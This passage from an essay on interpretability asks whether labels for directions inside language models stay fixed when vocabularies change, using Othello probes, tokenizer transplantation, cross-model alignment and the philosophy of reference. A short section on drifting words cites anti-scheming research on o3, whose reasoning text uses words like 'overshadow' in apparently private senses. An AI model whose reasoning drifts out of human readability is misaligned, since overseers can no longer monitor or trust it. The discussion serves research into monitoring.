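The evidence for "mine" and "yours" came from inside the model. Li and colleagues trained small nonlinear networks to read the stones' colours from the hidden states with an error of less than 2 per cent. Linear readouts did much worse until later that year, when Neel Nanda and colleagues switched the labels to "mine" and "yours" in the experiment described earlier. In 2024, Adam Karvonen used the same kind of labels to read the pieces from a language model trained on chess games.

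Preferring "mine" and "yours" to "black" and "white" is, to some extent, a preference for simple readouts. On Black's turns, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear readout trained on those turns alone would find the colours just as easily. We could also build a model with the same outputs in which a linear readout could find the colours on every turn. At one middle layer, we would reverse the part of the hidden state that represents the stones whenever it is White's turn, and have the next layer reverse it back. A researcher studying that model would conclude that "black" and "white" were the natural labels.

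The two labelings make different, testable predictions about steering. If a direction means "mine", adding it to the hidden state should make a stone count as the current player's, whoever's turn it is. If it means "black", it should do so only on black's turns and have the opposite effect on white's. Nanda and colleagues changed stones from "yours" to "mine" by adding such directions, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. "Mine" is therefore the better name for the direction in this model, though "black" describes the stone on the board equally well if one tracks whose turn it is.

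## What happens when the vocabulary is changed or scrambled

All the labelings discussed so far belong to models that use the same vocabulary during and after training. To find out how much the labelings depend on that vocabulary, researchers have to change it and see which labels remain.

### Renumbering the tokens

A language model receives text as whole numbers, so it never handles the string "roi" itself. A separate program, the tokenizer, replaces each token with a number before the text enters the model, and turns the number of the chosen output token back into a string.

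Let π be any reshuffling of the token numbers. If we move each token's input vector and unembedding row from position y to position π(y), the logit at π(y) becomes f(x) · g(y), the old logit at y. If we also renumber the tokenizer's list to match, the program reads and writes the same text as before, with the same hidden states. The numbers therefore mean nothing by themselves, which is why the theorems of Marconato and colleagues have to assume a shared vocabulary.

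Suppose we change only the tokenizer's list and leave the network's weights alone. In the four-token model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", we swap the string "roi" with "king" and "reine" with "queen". A step along (0, 1) now raises "king" and "queen", so a researcher would label the direction "English", and steering would seem to confirm it. With only four words, nothing contradicts this false label. With a full vocabulary, the researcher could detect the swap from context, though not from spelling, because "king" would keep appearing after "le".

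The first premise of the argument for anchored labels is that output words have a fixed identity. The network contains only a pattern of token use, so this identity depends on two links outside it. The tokenizer's list connects numbers to strings, and people connect the strings to meanings by using them.

### New vectors in every text

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, tested how far the pattern alone can go. They trained a transformer in which no token has a lasting identity. For each training text, every token gets a new random vector, which serves as both its input vector and its unembedding row until the text ends. The model must therefore give a text the same probability after any one-to-one exchange of symbols:

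p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every π

For example, "a big banana" has to be exactly as probable as "e cop cekeke".

Such a model can still make predictions, because the pattern of repeated symbols can help identify them. In a language with only two sentences, "ababab" and "babbbb", someone who doesn't know which letter is which can't tell after "aba" whether this is the first sentence or the second with its letters exchanged. If the fourth letter is "b", it must be the first, since the exchanged second sentence would continue with "a".

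Huang and colleagues prove that this works for any language. If there are d symbols and the text is longer than about d/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, the predictions of an ideal model of this kind differ on average by less than ε from those of a model that knows the symbols. The proof doesn't require the text to reveal every symbol. Usually, the next symbol either helps to narrow down the possible assignments or is about equally likely under all those that remain, so not knowing which one is correct barely affects the prediction. No amount of text would distinguish two symbols that people use in exactly the same way, for the same reason that some labels pass the exchange test.

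In practice, the model predicts text considerably worse when it loses the token identities. With single characters as tokens, it reached a perplexity of 3.38 after 511 characters, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. (A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely characters.) The difference is about three quarters of a bit of uncertainty per character, though Huang and colleagues call the results almost comparable. With 32,000 tokens the gap closed much more slowly, as the theorem suggests, because its bound then requires about 250 times as much text as with 128 characters.

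They also tested whether the real letters behind a cipher could be recovered from the hidden states, by freezing the model and training a small network to predict the true letter from the last hidden state. By the end of the text, this network got 99.6 per cent of the cipher key right on average. In a story in which Joe loses his "zat" to the wind, the network's main candidates for "z" were initially b, h, c and m. It settled on b near the end, after the word "zackward" had appeared in a description of the zat's flight.

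This is good evidence that structure can fix a symbol's role without a fixed vocabulary. But the names of the letters came from the small network, which had its own fixed table of letters and learned from the true ones. If Huang and colleagues had trained it on a consistently scrambled alphabet, it would presumably have given the scrambled names just as accurately.

### A new vocabulary on old layers

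A less drastic experiment keeps a trained network but replaces its vocabulary. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, trained a transformer to fill in blanked-out words in English text. They then froze its inner layers and replaced the English token vectors with new ones learned from text in a second language. The two vocabularies shared only a few control symbols, and the training used no translations. Next they put the English vectors back, trained the inner layers on an English task, and swapped in the second language's vectors.

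The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Averaged over 15 languages, the swapped models were right 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for models trained on both languages together and about 33 per cent for guessing. The swapped models that reached 70.0 per cent also learned new vectors for word positions and had noise added during training on the task. With new token vectors alone, accuracy was 67.8 per cent. On a harder test, which required finding answers in a passage, the version with new position vectors failed completely for Turkish and Hindi until the researchers added small trainable modules to each layer.

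So the inner layers needed tokens with roles similar to those of English words, but the tokens did not have to be English. Text in another language was enough to find suitable ones. If "animal" is the right label for a direction in these layers, it is probably still right when the text is in Greek, although Artetxe and colleagues measured task scores, not individual directions. They also found that grammar carried over less well than word meaning, so labels like "plural subject" may transfer less well too.

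The result doesn't hold for every network. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) applied the same method to a multilingual model, which then did much worse than it had without any changes. The paper's partial explanation is that this model keeps different languages, or at least different scripts, in different regions of its space, and new vectors that start out random fail to line up with the regions the frozen layers were trained to use. Starting vectors also made a small difference in *WECHSEL* (2021), where German models whose tokens began with the vectors of randomly chosen English tokens ended up slightly worse than models whose tokens began with fresh random vectors.

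More recent methods avoid a random start by using tokens that both vocabularies contain. *FOCUS* (2023) builds each new token's vector as a weighted average of the vectors of similar shared tokens. According to *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026), the developers of the Polish model family Bielik chose FOCUS for replacing their models' tokenizer because an abrupt change risks destroying what a model has learned.

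Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, take the idea further and skip training altogether. They look up the new token t in a donor model that already has it, and approximate its vector there with a few shared tokens j:

donor vector of t ≈ Σ αⱼ × (donor vector of j)

Then they use the same amounts αⱼ in the model that needs the token:

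new vector of t = Σ αⱼ × (own vector of j)

If the vector for "kitten" in the donor model is roughly 0.7 of "cat" plus 0.4 of "baby", the other model's vector for "kitten" is built by combining its own vectors for "cat" and "baby" in the same proportions. Researchers used this method to give the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo the vocabulary of Llama 3, building tens of thousands of vectors from about 71,000 shared tokens. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 64.5 to 62.2 per cent.

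That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the score was still 58.5 when every new token got a vector of zeros. Most of the test evidently uses tokens that both vocabularies share. Arithmetic is more informative. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 55.9 to 14.6 per cent. Mistral NeMo had learned numbers digit by digit, whereas Llama 3 has a single token for each group of up to three digits, so "123" became one unfamiliar token. When the researchers moved a vocabulary between two models that both use single digits, the drop was only 5.6 per cent of the original score. For numbers, the inner layers' computation seems to depend on how the vocabulary splits the text as well as on its meaning.

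In *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025) added more than 80,000 tokens to Google's Gemma 3 12B, mainly to improve its coverage of Ukrainian. They trained only the new tokens' vectors, keeping the old tokens' vectors and all the inner layers fixed. Training pushed the new vectors to reproduce the effect that the same stretch of text had on the original model's attention at layer 12.

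| Model | Multiple-choice tests | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 12B | 78.18 | 12.68 |
| New tokens, *FOCUS* only | 42.96 | 2.07 |
| New tokens after training | 77.27 | 11.81 |

Results varied within the writing average. Translation into Ukrainian fell from 14.4 to 8.7 points on one test but rose from 3.5 to 4.7 on another. With a rival method they tried, the model kept most of its ability to translate out of Ukrainian (21.9 of 26.3 points) but scored zero on the same test for translating into Ukrainian. The new tokens apparently worked as inputs but not as outputs. A lens that names directions by output tokens would have been of little use for the new words in that model, even though the inner layers handled them well.

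Experiments like this can't separate words from structure, because the old words stay fixed and work as a dictionary for the new ones. In *TokAlign*, Li, Zhang and Zong (2025) rely less on such a dictionary. They match tokens by which other tokens they occur with, although they still copy shared tokens directly. When they gave Pythia 1B, a small English-centred model, the vocabulary of Qwen2, its average perplexity over 13 languages started at about 120, compared with 340 for the best rival method. The original model's was 8.2, so matching by co-occurrence gave a better start but not a working model. Training then lowered perplexity to 6.9, but it also changed the inner layers, and any labels there may have changed with them.

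### Matching two spaces without a dictionary

If structure alone determines which vector in one model corresponds to which in another, it should be possible to match them without any shared words. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) for text encoders, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two encoders. The two sets are computed from different passages, and the method is given no information about which vectors belong together.

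The method learns a translation in each direction. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator is trained to produce vectors that the second network classifies as real. A vector translated into the other space and back must match the original, and translation must also preserve the distances between passages. Jha and colleagues tested this by translating a passage's vector and finding the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the other space. For GTE and GTR, two encoders with different designs, the nearest vector belonged to the right passage 91 per cent of the time, compared with zero without translation.

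This is strong evidence for structure, because the method had no vocabulary to rely on, but the result is fragile. Jha and colleagues had to train several times and keep the best run, and accuracy fell to zero when they removed any of the main constraints. Accuracy was 1 per cent with 10,000 vectors from the first encoder and 81 per cent with 50,000. Some translations of medical records succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, as did some involving CLIP, a model trained on both images and text. The method also works on vectors for whole passages, and it may not match individual directions inside a language model equally well.

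If neither of two vector spaces has labels for its concepts, even a perfect match between them doesn't supply any. Jha and colleagues could recover the topics of emails and medical records from translated vectors because they could feed words into the second encoder and see where the resulting vectors fell.

### Shared words as a dictionary

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They compare J-lens vectors, which carry a token's unembedding row back to an earlier layer, across 23 language models from five families. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 met their criteria, which included being a single token in all five tokenizers. For a sample of 1,456 words, they subtracted the average vector in each model and calculated the angle between every two words' vectors. They then measured how similar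 the models' tables of angles were, on a scale where unrelated tables score about 0 and proportional ones score 1.

| What they compared | Similarity between families |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors in late layers | 0.78 |
| The same, after removing the effect of which words occur together in text | 0.72 |
| Unembedding rows alone | 0.64 |
| J-lens vectors through untrained layers, with the trained unembedding | 0.57 |
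| J-lens vectors at the first layer | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors with the words shuffled in one model | 0.002 |

The unembeddings of different models already agree a good deal, and the trained layers add to this agreement. Shuffling the vocabulary destroys it, so the same words must occupy corresponding places in each model.

Angles normally depend on the choice of coordinates, but Murphy and Brostow show that the normalisation between layers restricts this choice. If we stretch one coordinate, a circle of hidden states becomes an ellipse. Normalisation then rescales each point by a different factor to return it to the circle, so no single matrix in the next layer can undo the stretch. The only coordinate changes allowed are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, which preserve angles. The angles are therefore fixed within the standard design, although a network with an extra correcting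 layer could have the same outputs and different angles. Murphy and Brostow also tried a measure that doesn't depend on coordinates, the covariance of two words' J-lens scores over real text, and the similarity was even higher, at 0.91.

They then tested whether a mapping learned from some words would work for others. They found the rotation that best mapped one model's vectors for 6,000 words onto another's, applied it to the first model's vectors for 300 different words, and used the results to steer the second model. Steering towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they checked whether each rotated vector had the same side effects on some 2,500 other words as the second model's own vector. The rank correlation was 0.72 in late layers, which is 92 per cent of the 0.78 reached by the best unrestricted linear map. The rotated vector made the intended word the second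 model's top prediction more than 95 per cent of the time.

The strings matter here only for deciding which vectors to pair. Image classifiers show this clearly because they have no strings. Murphy and Brostow used 19 classifiers trained to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered classes. Names such as "elephant" exist only in a list kept outside the network. A rotation fitted on nearly 600 class names still carried language-model vectors for other classes into the classifiers, where they multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20. The effect was 23 per cent as large as that of the classifier's own vector, and two thirds of it also went to closely related classes. There is therefore a rough match between words and classes that had only numbers during training.

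The results therefore support a modest version of the claim about vocabularies, that the pairing for some words largely determines the positions of others. Someone who mislabeled "elephant" in one model would get the wrong side effects in the next. Applying the vec2vec approach to J-lens vectors would be a good way to test whether the pairing is needed at all.

These experiments can't show that unnamed concepts have fixed labels. The words used for fitting and testing are all single tokens, and the rotation is defined only on the part of the space that the fitting words cover. Murphy and Brostow went a step beyond single words. They took directions for seven character traits from the replies of chat models, and moved them between models with a rotation fitted on the hidden states for 6,000 words that did not include the traits' names. On average, the moved directions had 57 per cent of the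 effect of the receiving model's own directions. This suggests that a rotation fitted on words can also move directions for more complicated things. But people had named the traits in advance, and used the names to find the matching directions in the receiving model. We could move an unnamed direction and compare its effects, but we would still have to decide what to call it.

### Words that drift

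The model's use of a string can also change while the string stays in the vocabulary. In Joe's story, a few sentences give "zat" its meaning. Similarly, when a programmer names a variable "apple" and stores a price in it, "apple" refers to that price.

Lasting drift is more of a problem for labels. When a model learns to predict human text, it is penalized for departing from the way people use words. Much of the later training of reasoning models instead rewards a correct final answer, and the intermediate text matters only insofar as it leads to one. As with the natural language autoencoders, swapping "hot" and "cold" throughout the intermediate text would not change the reward if the model translated back at the end. A complete swap is unlikely because training starts from ordinary English, but this reward does not prevent gradual change.

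*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in 2025 by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, includes reasoning text from the OpenAI model o3. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" recur in that text where their dictionary meanings make little sense. The model may use these words consistently in a sense of its own, or they may be filler that doesn't affect its reasoning. One could test this by replacing each word with a proposed paraphrase, or with an unrelated word, and checking whether the model's later steps change. A word that is a synonym only for the model, such as "lack", would pass this test even though the model doesn't use it in its ordinary sense.

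An accurate logit profile may therefore not be enough to produce a reliable label. A direction that raises the logit of "overshadow" is anchored to that token however the model uses it. If the model uses the word with a private meaning, then even when the lens works perfectly, a person who reads the label in its ordinary sense will misunderstand the direction.

### Do the output words refer?

Whether a model uses "elm" as people do is a separate question from whether its "elm" is about elms. Huang and colleagues relate their model to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get a meaning if they connect only to other symbols. They say their model is one step further from the physical world than an ordinary language model because even its symbols are unstable.

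The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave reasons to think that what a speaker's words refer to depends on more than the speaker's own contact with the world. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Kripke described how a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that goes back to the thing named. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They argue that the text a model learns from has a history that leads back to people who talked about elms, and that this may be enough for the model's word "elm" to refer to elms.

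The best reply comes from Kripke's account. He thought that speakers join a chain only if they intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. If a language model has no intentions, it may repeat a community's words without belonging to it, as a parrot does. A defender can point out that a model adjusts its use of "elm" to other people's far more closely than a parrot does, and that this is a kind of deference. Measuring token probabilities won't settle whether it is the right kind, because that depends on what an intention is. The reply is stronger for words that have drifted, because the deference has weakened there.

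History does help when strings in the tokenizer's list are exchanged. The number that used to produce "roi" acquired its role in the network from French speakers' talk of kings, and rewriting the list after training doesn't change that history. On this account, the original list is right and the altered program misspells its words, even though the network's weights fit both lists equally well. An image classifier's number for "elephant" acquired its role from people sorting photographs of elephants, and it may be linked to the animals without any word.

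A hidden direction is connected to things in the world less directly than a word is, because speakers pass on words, not directions. If "roi" and "reine" refer to French-speaking people's kings and queens, a direction that makes both words more likely can be connected to those kings and queens through the words, but no more strongly than the words are. A direction that no word or phrase picks out has no such connection, at least until someone coins a word for it and other people start to use it.
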